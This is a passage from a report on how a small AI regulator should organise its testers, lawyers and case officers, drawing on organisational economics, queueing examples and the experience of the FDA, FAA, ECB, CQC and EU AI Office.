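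Herbert Simon replied in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that such principles are like proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. He showed this with two memos about the same small health department. One recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse, because the health officer has too many people to supervise. The other recommends abolishing both posts, because they put an unnecessary layer between the health officer and the staff. Each memo follows an accepted principle, but neither principle specifies how many people one manager should supervise.

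Unity of command also conflicts with specialisation. If an accountant in a school department obeys only the educator in charge, the finance department cannot give the accountant instructions about accounting. Simon thought that real organisations usually put expertise ahead of unity of command, and that the resulting confusion might be worth accepting. When two experts disagree, the one backed by formal authority tends to win. An AI regulator that puts its testers under lawyers should therefore expect legal arguments to prevail over technical ones.

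Simon argued that even purpose and process differ only in degree. A testing division, for example, practises a skill but also serves the purpose of finding dangerous models. To understand a structure, one has to know which decisions each person makes and whose advice they receive. In the safety report case, this means knowing who decides whether one attempt per exercise is enough.

Georgiou, in *A Blast at the Past*, argues that Simon's critique relies on flawed and misleading arguments. Simon concedes in his own article that Gulick had discussed when each way of grouping might suit, so Gulick's position was less crude than the comparison with proverbs suggests. Simon's practical advice is still sound. He recommends that managers list every relevant criterion and weigh them against one another, as an architect weighs cupboard space against a larger living room. Simon did not provide the weights,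 and economists have since tried to work some of them out.

### Sending only the hard questions to experts

The economist Luis Garicano modelled an organisation in which expertise is costly. Generalists see every problem first, solve the common ones and pass the exceptions to experts. The experts then spend no time on questions that somebody with less training could answer.

Suppose each case officer meets 50 technical questions a year and can answer 80 per cent of them. The other 10 go to a tester, who needs five days for each, so a tester with 150 days available can support three officers. If better training lets officers answer 90 per cent, each passes on only five questions, and the same tester can support six officers. Training generalists can therefore do as much to relieve testers as hiring more of them.

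Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies have supported many implications of such models. The research they survey covers topics such as wages, company growth and international trade, so it supports organising a regulator this way only indirectly.

The main difficulty for generalists reviewing safety reports is recognising the questions they cannot answer. A case officer who overlooks an important footnote in the cyber chapter may not send the chapter to a tester. Testers can help by writing a checklist, which might cover how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether the developer had switched off its safeguards. They can also read a random sample of the chapters that officers judged to be fine.

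### Specialisation against coordination

Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, modelled a different problem, keeping specialists' work consistent when circumstances change. They cite a Kodak camera for which several groups designed parts at the same time, from the same basic plan. Each group made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, and the parts did not fit together.

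An organisation can avoid this by making everyone follow a fixed plan. People can then specialise as much as they like, because their colleagues know in advance what they will do. Alternatively, it can let people respond to what they find and group related tasks together, so that they have fewer changes to explain to colleagues. Dessein and Santos describe tasks given to one employee, but note that the mathematics is the same for a unit with one manager.

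In the model, an organisation has *n* tasks and puts *t* of them in each group. Every task should fit its own circumstances, which has importance *φ*, and should fit the other tasks, which has importance *β*. A message between groups gets through with probability *p*. Someone who discovers a surprise should then respond only in part, by the fraction

*φ* / (*φ* + *β*(1 − *p*)(*n* − *t*)).

For example, suppose a regulator has four tasks: reading the report, testing the model, judging the law and choosing a remedy. Suppose also that *φ* is 1, *β* is 2 and *p* is one half. If each task has its own division, a tester who finds something odd should change course only a quarter as far as the finding justifies, because the other divisions will probably not follow. If one group handles all four tasks, the tester can respond in full.

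The table adds the loss per task from work that fits badly to the loss from reduced specialisation, which is 0.2 for each extra task in a group. All the figures are illustrative. Surprises vary twice as much in the first column of losses as in the second.

| Tasks in each group | Cost when cases often surprise | Cost when cases are predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (four divisions) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
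| 4 (one mixed unit) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Separate divisions work best when cases are predictable, and the mixed unit works best when surprises are common. Groups of two are never the best choice. They lose some specialisation, yet half the tasks are still outside each group, so staff have to hold back from responding to surprises almost as much as in separate divisions. Dessein and Santos find more generally that organisations that are only somewhat adaptive tend to do worse than very rigid or very adaptive ones. Better communication doesn't clearly favour either structure, because it makes separate divisions easier to coordinate but also makes it worthwhile to respond more often, which increases the need for coordination.

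The whole organisation need not take one form. The model treats every task as equally dependent on every other, but a lawyer and a case officer work together far more often than a lawyer and a biologist. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) found that an organisation with little attention to spare should coordinate only a few tasks closely and let the rest follow a plan.

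### The cost of splitting scarce testers

Neither Garicano's example nor the table above includes waiting time, which can matter most in a small regulator. Suppose three cyber testers are each busy 80 per cent of the time. Requests arrive at random and take one week's work on average, though many take only a day or two and a few take several weeks. If the testers share one queue and whoever is free takes the next request, they finish a request an average of 2.1 weeks after it arrives. If each tester belongs to a separate team with its own queue, the average is 5 weeks.

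The work itself takes a week either way, but splitting the testers lengthens the wait before it starts from 1.1 weeks to 4. This is because one tester can be idle while requests pile up for another, which can't happen with a shared queue. The difference grows quickly as the testers get busier.

| Share of time the testers are busy | One shared queue | Three separate queues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 weeks | 2 weeks |
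| 80% | 2.1 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 90% | 3.7 weeks | 10 weeks |

For a lone tester, the average time in weeks is 1 / (1 − load), so at 80 per cent load it is 1 / 0.2 = 5. If each team had two testers and twice as many requests, the average would fall to 2.8 weeks.

Pooling looks clearly better on these figures, but a case that goes through several pools waits in each of them. If the regulator also has three case officers and three lawyers, as busy as the testers, and each discipline's part of a case takes a week on average, it could organise its staff in two ways. It could have three specialist divisions that take each case in turn, or three cross-disciplinary teams, each with one person from every discipline the case needs, whose members work on a case at the same time.

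| Disciplines the case needs | Specialist divisions in turn | Cross-disciplinary teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 4.2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 6.2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 8.3 weeks | 5 weeks |

The teams become faster once a case needs three disciplines. They are also faster when specialists pass questions back and forth, because even a question that takes one day to answer waits about 1.1 weeks in a division's queue. The doubtful cyber evaluation goes from the case officer to a tester and a lawyer, then back to the tester with a question, and then to the lawyer again. If each of the last two steps takes a day's work, the divisions need about 8.8 weeks, and by then the developer has released the model.

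The teams average 5 weeks only if all three members take up a case together. If each member works through a separate pile, the case waits for the slowest of them, and the average rises to about 8 weeks. A team whose members do not coordinate their calendars can therefore be slower than divisions. The divisions could save time by all reading the report as soon as it arrives, but a lawyer cannot judge the breach until a tester has explained what is wrong with the evaluation.

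The 5-week average delay comes from tying each team to particular developers, not from mixing disciplines. If the three teams shared one queue and any of them could take the next case, the average would be 2.1 weeks, even with all the disciplines included. But the regulator would lose what a team learns from dealing with the same developer for years, so managers have to decide how much that knowledge is worth.

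### Standards, isolation and careers

Keeping specialists together can make their work consistent as well as fast. A division of testers can agree on how many attempts a model should get at a task and apply that rule to every developer. If the testers are in separate teams, somebody has to bring them together regularly, or each team will develop its own rule.

An isolated tester also finds it harder to keep up with the field. Allen, Lee and Tushman (1977), in *The Relation of Internal Communication and R&D Project Performance*, cite many studies suggesting that an engineer's best source of information is a colleague in the same organisation. In one study, which Thomas Allen later summarised, engineers in different organisations worked on identical problems. The better performers got a larger share of their ideas from colleagues.

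Allen (1986), in *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity*, turned this into a rule for research laboratories. Engineers should stay in a specialist department if their field changes quickly and the assignment is long, because they would otherwise fall behind. They can join a project team if the field is stable or the assignment is short. The more the parts of a project depend on one another, the more of its engineers should join the team. Companies usually did the opposite, leaving engineers in their departments for short projects and moving them into separate teams for long ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, some aerospace and electronics firms lost touch with their own technologies this way.

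This is compatible with Dessein and Santos's preference for mixed groups when things change, because they mean that individual cases are unpredictable, whereas Allen means that specialists' knowledge goes out of date. Frontier AI has both problems. Each new model may raise questions that no procedure covers, which is a reason to bring disciplines together. But there is also reason to keep testers together, because testing methods change within months. A regulator can get some of the benefit of each arrangement by lending testers to mixed teams for short periods.

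Allen expected computers to help more with coordinating projects than with keeping engineers up to date, because engineers learned little from documents. That reason is weaker now that a tester can ask an AI system to explain a new paper. However, much of what a regulator's testers know comes from developers' confidential results, and testers still learn this best from the colleague who handled the case.

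A specialist division can also offer testers better careers. It can promote a good tester to senior tester, then head of testing. In a mixed team of three, the only promotion may be to team manager, a job with little testing in it. The tester's manager may also be a lawyer who cannot tell careful testing from careless testing and so rewards whoever finishes fastest. A regulator with only three cyber testers loses a third of its capacity in that field if one leaves to work for a developer.

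### The risk of capture

Capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. A team that deals with one developer all year is more at risk of capture than a division that deals with twelve. The team's members hear the company's explanations every week, may come to like the people who give them, and may hope to work for the company one day. In the safety report case, the developer might say that repeated attempts cost too much, and a tester who had accepted similar explanations before might accept this one.

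Testers in a specialist division move between developers, so they are harder to win over and can compare one company's excuses with another's practice. But they may have trained with the developers' staff and share their view of what counts as a good test. A regulator can guard against both kinds of influence by rotating people between developers and having someone from another team read the most important decisions before it issues them.

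### When mixed teams do better

Research on team diversity gives some support to mixing disciplines. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (2007), by Sujin and Irwin Horwitz, combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams performed better when their members differed in expertise and other job-related characteristics. Differences such as age and sex had no clear effect. The average gain was small, so diversity alone is unlikely to improve a team's performance much.

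*Work Group Diversity and Group Performance* (Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan, 2004) offers an explanation for the mixed results of research on team diversity. Diverse teams do better when members share and thoroughly discuss what they know, but they lose this advantage when members split into camps that distrust each other. A uniform team is therefore a reasonable choice for a familiar task within one discipline, such as repeating a standard cyber test, because its members have less to explain to one another. A mixed team has more to gain on an unfamiliar case, as long as its lawyers are willing to ask basic questions and its testers are willing to answer them.

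Uniform groups also tend to share blind spots. Baldwin and Black cite Diane Vaughan's study of the US space shuttle programme, in which engineers used the methods they had learned in engineering school to decide which risks deserved attention. Those methods also shaped how people throughout NASA understood and reported risk. A group of cyber testers might argue over whether the model's score should be 12 or 25 without asking why the developer set its danger level at 20. A lawyer, who has to justify the regulator's decision in court, is more likely to raise that question.

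### Two bosses in a matrix structure

A matrix structure tries to keep the advantages of both arrangements. The tester belongs to the testing division, whose head looks after standards and training, but also works for a team leader responsible for the case. The two may make reasonable requests that the tester cannot both satisfy. In the safety report case, the head of testing may want the tester to repeat the exercises with ten attempts each, which takes three weeks, while the team leader may want a written opinion by Friday because the release date is close.

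Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, studied how project managers and department heads shared influence in 104 project teams from ten organisations, including two government laboratories. They asked engineers which of the two had more influence over their work, pay and assignments, and which had more influence in the wider organisation. Senior managers rated performance highest in projects where the two had equal influence inside the team but the project manager had more influence outside it.

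Katz and Allen had predicted that balance would work best everywhere, so their findings did not just confirm their expectations. It is less certain that managers' influence made projects succeed, because success may also give a manager influence. The ratings also relied on senior managers' opinions, although the four or five who rated a typical project largely agreed.

The study also describes "paper matrix" structures, in which two bosses have equal power only on the organisation chart. If the department head alone tells an engineer about a pay rise, the engineer will conclude that only the department head matters, even if both managers made the decision. A regulator that wants testers to take team leaders seriously has to give those leaders influence over pay and promotion that the testers can see.

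*When Two Bosses Are Better Than One* (Levinthal and Workiewicz, 2018) notes that empirical findings on whether matrix structures work conflict, and uses a computer simulation to study how they perform in settings of different complexity. The management professor Matthew Bidwell told Knowledge at Wharton that "lightweight matrices", which have a clear line of authority, are common. Simon found a similar compromise easier to defend than strict unity of command. Under this compromise, an employee may take instructions from several people but knows whom to obey if they conflict.

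A small regulator can reduce the conflict further by dividing the decisions. The head of testing could decide whether a technical finding is sound, and the team leader could decide what to do about it and when. The team leader could then send the Article 91 request on Friday without waiting for the new test, but could not remove the tester's doubts from the file. If the two still disagreed about how the tester should spend the next three weeks, the director would decide.

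### A decision rule for the 36-person unit

These arguments lead to a rule that managers can apply to each discipline separately, instead of choosing one structure for everybody.

| Question about the discipline | Keep it in a specialist division | Place it in cross-disciplinary teams |
|---|---|---|
| How many disciplines does its typical case need? | One or two | Three or more, or two with many questions back and forth |
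| How many such experts would each team have? | Fewer than two | Two or more |
| What changes fastest? | The discipline's own methods | The problems that cases raise |

When the answers conflict, the regulator should usually decide by how scarce the expertise is. It can lend a pooled expert to a team for two weeks, but it cannot easily share an expert who belongs to one team and has a full queue there. The thresholds come from the queueing example, so they assume busy staff and small groups. A regulator whose testers were busy only half the time would lose little by placing them in teams.

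Suppose the illustrative unit has 12 case officers, 8 lawyers, 12 testers and 4 managers and assistants. The testers include three for cyber risks and two for chemical and biological risks. The unit is considering three teams, each responsible for four of the 12 developers it regulates.

The case officers belong in the teams because they deal with developers every week, their cases raise new problems, and there are enough of them to put four in each team. Six of the lawyers should join them, two per team, because formal action nearly always needs a lawyer and a case officer to consult repeatedly. At 80 per cent load, a pair of lawyers takes 2.8 weeks on average to finish a request, compared with 1.4 weeks if all six shared a queue. The extra delay is acceptable if having lawyers in the teams avoids two or more trips between divisions. The other two lawyers can handle work that concerns no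 particular developer, such as reporting to other institutions.

The testers should stay in one division and join teams for single cases. If they were split permanently among the teams, three teams would get one cyber tester each, and one team would have nobody for chemical and biological risks. Testing methods also change quickly, so testers need to work alongside one another to keep up. To reduce the risk of capture, the regulator could limit the total time a tester is assigned to any one developer, for example to six months.

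Garicano's model gives a rough idea of how much of the testers' time routine questions would take. If each of the 12 case officers sends the testers 10 questions a year and each question takes five days, the questions take up 600 of the testers' 1,800 available days. Halving the number of questions through training and a good checklist would free 300 days, enough for one more of the thorough model tests in the illustrative budget.

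Under this arrangement, a case officer uses the checklist to spot the single attempts in the developer's report and sends the cyber chapter to the testing division. The chapter waits about a week there, rather than the four weeks it would wait for a tester tied to one team. The tester then stays with the case until the team has sent its request, so the lawyer can ask about the score without a second wait. The most serious cases may justify a temporary full-time team, but with only two or three testers in each field, the unit can staff very few of these teams at once.

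The answer would change if the unit grew. With nine cyber testers, it could put three in each team, and each group would finish requests in 2.1 weeks, the same time as the original pool of three. Managers would then only have to keep the three groups' standards consistent, perhaps through a monthly meeting and a shared test manual.

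## What medicines, aviation and bank regulators learned about structure

The rule for the 36-person unit comes from economic models and an invented queue. Older regulators have tried similar arrangements with real staff, so their experience is a useful but rough check on the rule.

### Cancer drugs at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organises its work mainly by type of product. One centre reviews drugs, another biological products such as cell therapies, and a third medical devices. A new cancer treatment can involve more than one centre, for example when doctors use a genetic test to decide which patients should get a drug. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told the FDA to set up at least one institute to coordinate work on a major disease across the centres. The FDA opened its Oncology Center of Excellence in January 2017.

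The old centres continued alongside the new one. Reviewers of cancer drugs kept their posts in the drugs centre, where statisticians and clinical pharmacologists (who study how the body processes a drug) still have their own offices. This is close to a matrix structure, with cancer specialists leading the assessment and other disciplines contributing staff.

In 2019 the FDA extended part of this approach to other diseases. It expanded its Office of New Drugs from six offices to eight and from 19 clinical divisions to 27, so that each division covered a narrower group of diseases. Reviewers in each discipline used to write their own review of an application, and senior officials had to reconcile them. Under the new format, the team writes one assessment organised around the main questions about the drug, such as whether its benefits outweigh a side effect. Although the assessment combines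 disciplines, the same reorganisation gave toxicologists divisions of their own.

The FDA normally aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, but it has reviewed some cancer treatments much faster. In July 2018 it approved a new use of the breast cancer drug ribociclib less than a month after the company applied. This was the first approval under a pilot programme called Real-Time Oncology Review, which lets reviewers see the main trial results before the company submits the full application.

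The pilot programme makes the review time hard to interpret, because the official count starts when the full application arrives. If reviewers spend three months on early data and one month on the full application, the official time is one month but the work took four. Ribociclib was also already on sale, so the FDA knew a good deal about its safety. And the FDA had organised its cancer drug reviewers by type of cancer since 2011, years before the new centre opened. A fair test of the centre would compare similar applications from before and after 2017, include the time spent on early data, and check whether faster approvals led to more safety problems later.

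### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a software function called MCAS had pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft in 2017, asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the aircraft. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

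Boeing designed the 737's MCAS software for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. It had analysed the possible failures of the high-speed version, Revision C. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The reason was that Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

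Boeing also assumed that several mistaken activations of MCAS were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft's balance after each. The crews on the two accident flights did not react as Boeing had assumed. The company had not fully assessed what else pilots might have to handle if a sensor failed, such as several alarms at once.

Nobody at the FAA could easily see all this in one place, because Boeing had written many of its documents as revisions of those for the previous 737 and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. A summary of the possible failures reached the FAA too late to influence the design. At Boeing, the team that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the review team could not establish whether an independent group coordinated the analyses.

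One calculation shows how an error can go unnoticed when it involves two specialisms. The chance of a hazardous MCAS failure had to be no more than one in 10 million. The safety assessment multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on aircraft handling, and the review team thought it was meant for choosing flight tests. Someone who knew both fields would have been more likely to question its use in a safety calculation.

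The FAA's staff also worked in separate groups. Test pilots worked on certification, while pilots in another group judged how airline crews would use the aircraft and what training they needed. The draft crew manual described MCAS until early 2016, when the description was removed, and no formal process required every discipline to agree to the change. The pilots who decided on training therefore did not fully understand what MCAS did.

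Delegation made the problem worse. Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve some work on its behalf. It initially let Boeing's unit of these employees accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the aircraft, and more later. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff, then delegated those too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, compared with 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. The office had 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work.

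These facts support assessing a product as a whole, but they are weaker evidence against specialist divisions. The FAA's oversight office was already organised around one company, Boeing, and it still missed the change to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, but under any structure, more involvement would have required more experienced engineers and better information from Boeing.

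The review team recommended that the FAA examine how every design change affects the whole aircraft, bring certification and operational staff together, and reject descriptions of a function that are spread over several documents. In December 2020 Congress limited the FAA's power to delegate decisions on critical safety features. The software also changed. The safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2021) include the reliance on a single sensor and the way MCAS could reset and repeat its commands.

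Accident figures are unlikely to show soon whether the new arrangements work. The review team put the worldwide rate at about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If a reform had no effect and the rate stayed at one in 3 million, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no fatal crash in the next 3 million flights. Counts of serious AI accidents may be just as slow to show whether a reform has worked.

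An AI regulator could face the same problem when a developer tests a model, then gives it new tools and submits only a short update to its safety report. The illustrative unit could make one case officer responsible for a single, current description of each model. The tester and the lawyer would both have to agree before a developer's change counted as minor.

### One team for each large bank

Until November 2014, national authorities with substantially different powers supervised the euro area's banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) then took over supervising the most important banks and created a Joint Supervisory Team for each one. An ECB coordinator leads each team, and the other members come from the ECB and the national authorities. Separate "horizontal" units do specialist work across banks, such as checking the models that banks use to calculate their risks, and other staff inspect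 banks on their premises.

The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) counted 129 of these teams. The auditors saw benefits in people from several countries sharing their methods, but they found serious problems with staffing. The ECB wanted a quarter of team members to be its own staff and three quarters to come from national authorities. With 403 posts budgeted at the ECB, that meant about 1,209 people from the national authorities. They offered 1,005 in October 2013 and 834 in June 2014, and by January 2015 they were providing 801. The ECB said the first drop was partly a correction, because the earlier figure had included inspectors and other staff who did not belong in the teams.

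The ECB could not make the national authorities send more people. It could reject someone they proposed, but it had no procedure for judging candidates, and none of the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questions had ever had a candidate rejected. The ECB wrote to the authorities in 2015 to ask for more staff, but seven still provided fewer than it wanted. It told them that it had only about 60 per cent as many people per bank for day-to-day supervision as the American bank supervisors had.

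The teams supervising small banks suffered most. Teams averaged 43.6 full-time staff for the largest and most complex banks, and 4.8 for the smallest. Most coordinators for smaller banks led two to four teams at once, and one led five. The ECB set the size of each team mainly by the bank's size and complexity, using data it had not updated since 2013, and gave risk very little weight. So when a small bank became riskier, its team had more required tasks but did not necessarily get more staff.

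The teams also had the two-boss problem of a matrix structure. The coordinator instructed national staff on the bank's supervision, but their own authority decided their appraisals and careers. Four fifths of the authorities that replied to the auditors had received the ECB's feedback on their staff's work, and only a third said they used it. This arrangement is close to what Katz and Allen called a paper matrix. The auditors warned that national staff might put their authority's other work first.

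The specialist units also caused some confusion. The ECB's internal review found cases in which a team's national members consulted specialists in their own country while its ECB members asked the ECB's specialists for the same thing. This duplicated work and delayed decisions. A small AI regulator is less likely to have two sets of specialists, but the same could happen if its case officers asked the testing division a question while a lawyer in the same team asked an outside laboratory.

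Capture was another concern. The ECB's guide recommended that coordinators generally come from a different country than their bank, but 18 of 123 coordinators shared their bank's nationality. In most teams for the largest banks, at least 70 per cent of the staff came from the bank's home country. The ECB planned to move coordinators and other team members to a different bank every three to five years.

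The staffing problem lasted, and the auditors later found that nine of 22 national supervisors provided too few people for the teams (Cyprus Mail, *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk*, 2023). In its reply, the ECB (2023) acknowledged that in 2021 it could not find staff for 10 per cent of the priority investigations in one group and 26 per cent in another.

The ECB has nevertheless kept the teams. It regrouped its supervision by type of bank, with separate units for horizontal work and inspections. Retail Banker International's *ECB overhauls regulatory arm to strengthen banking supervision* reported that this would add no staff. The directors named in Banco de España's *ECB appoints three Directors General for banking supervision* still divide the work in much the same way. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes the teams as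 each bank's main point of contact. The ECB now plans their work together with inspections and horizontal reviews, so that two groups do not examine the same topic at the same bank.

The clearest measured improvement in European banks is the fall in bad loans, which borrowers are not repaying as agreed. These fell by 48 per cent, from €866 billion in early 2017 to about €450 billion at the end of 2020. The ECB credits its policy on bad loans, which began in 2017 with guidance on how banks should identify and manage them. It later added expectations about how much money banks should set aside to cover them. The joint teams helped to apply the policy, but specialist divisions could have applied it too, so the fall is little evidence of which structure is better.

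If the illustrative AI unit copied the ECB and gave each of the 12 developers it supervises a separate team, each team would have three people, even if every manager and assistant joined one. The ECB's teams for the smallest euro-area banks averaged 4.8 people, and an ECB review found that resources for the smallest teams were very constrained. Sharing three teams among the 12 developers is more realistic.

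### A health regulator that went back to specialists

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, family doctors and care homes, has changed its structure several times. It began in 2009 with generalist inspectors. After critical reports, it introduced larger, more expert teams and three chief inspectors in 2013. A decade later it mixed the teams again, and by the end of 2025 it had returned to specialists.

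The CQC merged its teams for hospitals, primary care and adult social care into local ones. Its *Changing our operational teams* (2022) reasonably argued that, because patients move between services, a team that knew every service in an area would see problems that separate teams missed. For instance, a patient might leave hospital and find that no care home was ready. The CQC promised that experts in each type of service would still carry out the assessments.

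At the CQC, people with a background in social care inspected hospitals without ever having worked in one. Mike Richards's 2024 review, which the regulator published, describes how four regional directors replaced 12 deputy chief inspectors, each of whom had covered one sector in one region. Many of the managers below the directors also lacked experience of the services they oversaw. Inspectors could still ask senior specialists for advice. But an inspector who does not know what to look for in a hospital may not know when to ask, as with the generalists in Garicano's model.

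The CQC's mixed teams brought sectors together but also split the inspector's job, which one person had previously done from start to finish. An inspector visited the service, and an assessor who had never been there wrote the report. By the time of Richards's review, the CQC had recognised that the split did not work and was reversing it.

The number of inspections and assessments fell by 58 per cent, from almost 15,800 in 2019 to 6,700 in 2023, according to Dash's *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024). The new structure cannot explain all of this drop, because the reorganisation took place only in 2023 and the pandemic began in 2020. New computer systems, which worked badly, and a new method of assessment also arrived at around the same time as the mixed teams. Dash's evidence on expertise is more direct, because staff and care providers consistently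 reported that inspectors had lost credibility.

In October 2024 the CQC promised to reorganise around sector expertise (CQC, 2024). It now has four inspectorates, for hospitals, primary care, adult social care and mental health. Richards, by then its chair, confirmed that the specialist teams were in place (CQC, 2026).

Output has risen since. CQC (2025) reports that it completed 50 per cent more assessments in November 2025 than a year earlier and cut a backlog of about 500 unfinished reports to four. But that year it also changed its leadership, improved its data and set a target of 9,000 published assessments by September 2026. Its total had reached 4,308 by late December. If that count starts in April, when the CQC set the target, it is equivalent to almost 6,000 a year. That is still fewer than in 2023, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same work.

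The CQC's specialists are experts in a type of service, whereas an AI regulator's specialists are experts in a discipline such as law or testing. A CQC hospital team can include doctors, nurses and inspectors, so in that respect it is cross-disciplinary. The failure of the mixed teams is best read as a warning against treating inspection as a general skill. An AI regulator would repeat the mistake if it treated testing as a general skill and sent a cyber tester to judge safeguards against biological weapons.

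### How much weight the cases can bear

All four regulators had to combine a view of the whole product or company with expert knowledge of its parts. The FDA and the ECB put a team or centre in charge of the whole and kept separate specialist units. At the FAA, nobody had a complete and current view of MCAS, and at the CQC, people meant to take a wider view lacked knowledge of the services they dealt with. This fits the proposed structure for the illustrative unit, in which teams follow developers and a testing division lends them experts.

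However, the four cases also fit other explanations, because each reform changed more than the structure. The FDA let companies send data early, and the ECB introduced common rules along with common teams. To separate the effects, a regulator would need to change the structure in some places and the other things elsewhere, and none of these four did.

The regulators did not assign structures at random. The ECB gives its largest teams to its largest and most complex banks. If those banks have more problems, a simple comparison will make large teams look harmful. For cancer drugs, the comparison is biased in the opposite direction. These drugs often treat patients with few alternatives, so the FDA has a reason to review them quickly whatever its structure.

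Inquiries bias the evidence further because they usually follow disasters. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators use specialist divisions and 20 use mixed units, and that 5 per cent of each group fail badly. Inquiries will then examine four regulators with specialist divisions and one with mixed units. A reader of the five reports might conclude that specialist divisions are four times as dangerous, although both structures fail at the same rate. Investigators will also find poor communication at each regulator that failed, but they would probably find it at successful regulators too if they looked.

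A new AI regulator could gather slightly better evidence on how well its own structure works. The illustrative unit could introduce its arrangement in one of the three teams first, choose that team at random, and keep computer systems and procedures unchanged for six months. Staff would record how long each case took, and someone from outside the team would check a sample of decisions for errors. Three teams are too few for a reliable statistical result, but managers would see a large difference before they reorganised the other two.

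## How AI oversight bodies are organised today

AI oversight bodies differ mainly in how far they separate the people who can test a model from the people who can give its developer orders. The EU's AI Office has both groups in neighbouring units. The British and American governments employ testers who cannot give developers orders, and California's safety law relies on agencies that mainly do other work. Many EU countries are still deciding where to put each group.

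### Two enforcement units in the EU AI Office

The Office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit enforce the AI Act. The other four mainly promote AI, through robotics research, innovation policy, projects for the public good, and work on health and life science. One adviser covers science and the other international affairs. The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so its staff prepare decisions that the Commission takes in its own name.

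The two enforcement units are specialist divisions, because one does mostly legal work and the other mostly technical work. Many of the safety unit's technical staff have a background in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Transformer names early recruits from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. These staff are hard to replace because the Office advertised jobs at the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.

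The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. tportal reports that Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it in the meantime. For about 18 months, the person who would settle disagreements between the two units also ran one of them. The new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but had not worked in AI safety. Bertuzzi (2025) reported at the time of the appointment that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser, a year after applications for the post had closed. A strong scientific adviser could help, because a head from outside the field needs someone senior to say which technical objections are serious.

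### How a case passes between the units

When the Office opened in 2024, EUbusiness reported that the compliance unit would help with investigations and administer sanctions, while the safety unit would identify the systemic risks of very capable models. Two years later, tportal described the safety unit as the body that can demand access to models, order safety measures and impose fines. Both accounts may be right. The powers legally belong to the Commission, so the safety unit can lead a case while the compliance unit does the legal work.

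Whichever unit leads, a safety case needs both testers and lawyers, and it can go back and forth between them like the safety report in the earlier example of specialist divisions. If the testers doubt a developer's safeguards against biological misuse, the case may change hands four times before a senior official sees it: for the testers' findings, the lawyers' question, the testers' answer and the draft request.

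If each unit worked like the illustrative pool of three people who are busy 80 per cent of the time, every handover would add about 1.1 weeks of waiting, or 4.4 weeks in all. The real units have more than 30 people each, which should shorten the wait unless only two or three people in each unit know about biological misuse.

Copyright cases are simpler because the lawyers can do most of the work alone, so the split between lawyers and other staff causes few problems there. It causes the most problems in safety cases, where a delay could be dangerous. The Office's first requests for information also separated the two subjects, with different sets for safety and copyright.

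Public criticism of the Office has mostly concerned its resources and its access to developers, not the split. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced and says independent evaluators who can assess frontier models are even scarcer. According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that money alone would not be enough. Farrell thinks the Commission also has to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. Delescluse has defended the unit's progress, saying it already talks to most providers of the most advanced models.

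The decision rule for the illustrative unit supports keeping the testers together but putting lawyers on the case teams. The Office could therefore assign a lawyer from the compliance unit to each safety case on the day it opens, which would remove most of the handovers without moving anybody permanently.

The balance between the units also matters as the Office grows. In July 2026 it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These posts probably overlap with the 40 or so planned for 2027. If nearly all the new posts went to testers, the safety unit would produce more findings than the lawyers could turn into cases.

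Some questions do not clearly belong to either unit. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers make decisions the Office hardly sees, such as what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers report the results but do not have to identify these decisions as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the types of decision involved, so that companies would have to show what they chose but could still choose freely. The developer in the earlier example made such a choice when it gave its model one attempt at each hacking exercise. A tester can say that one attempt is too few, but whether the law requires more is a legal question. A case officer with a list of such choices would at least know to ask both questions.

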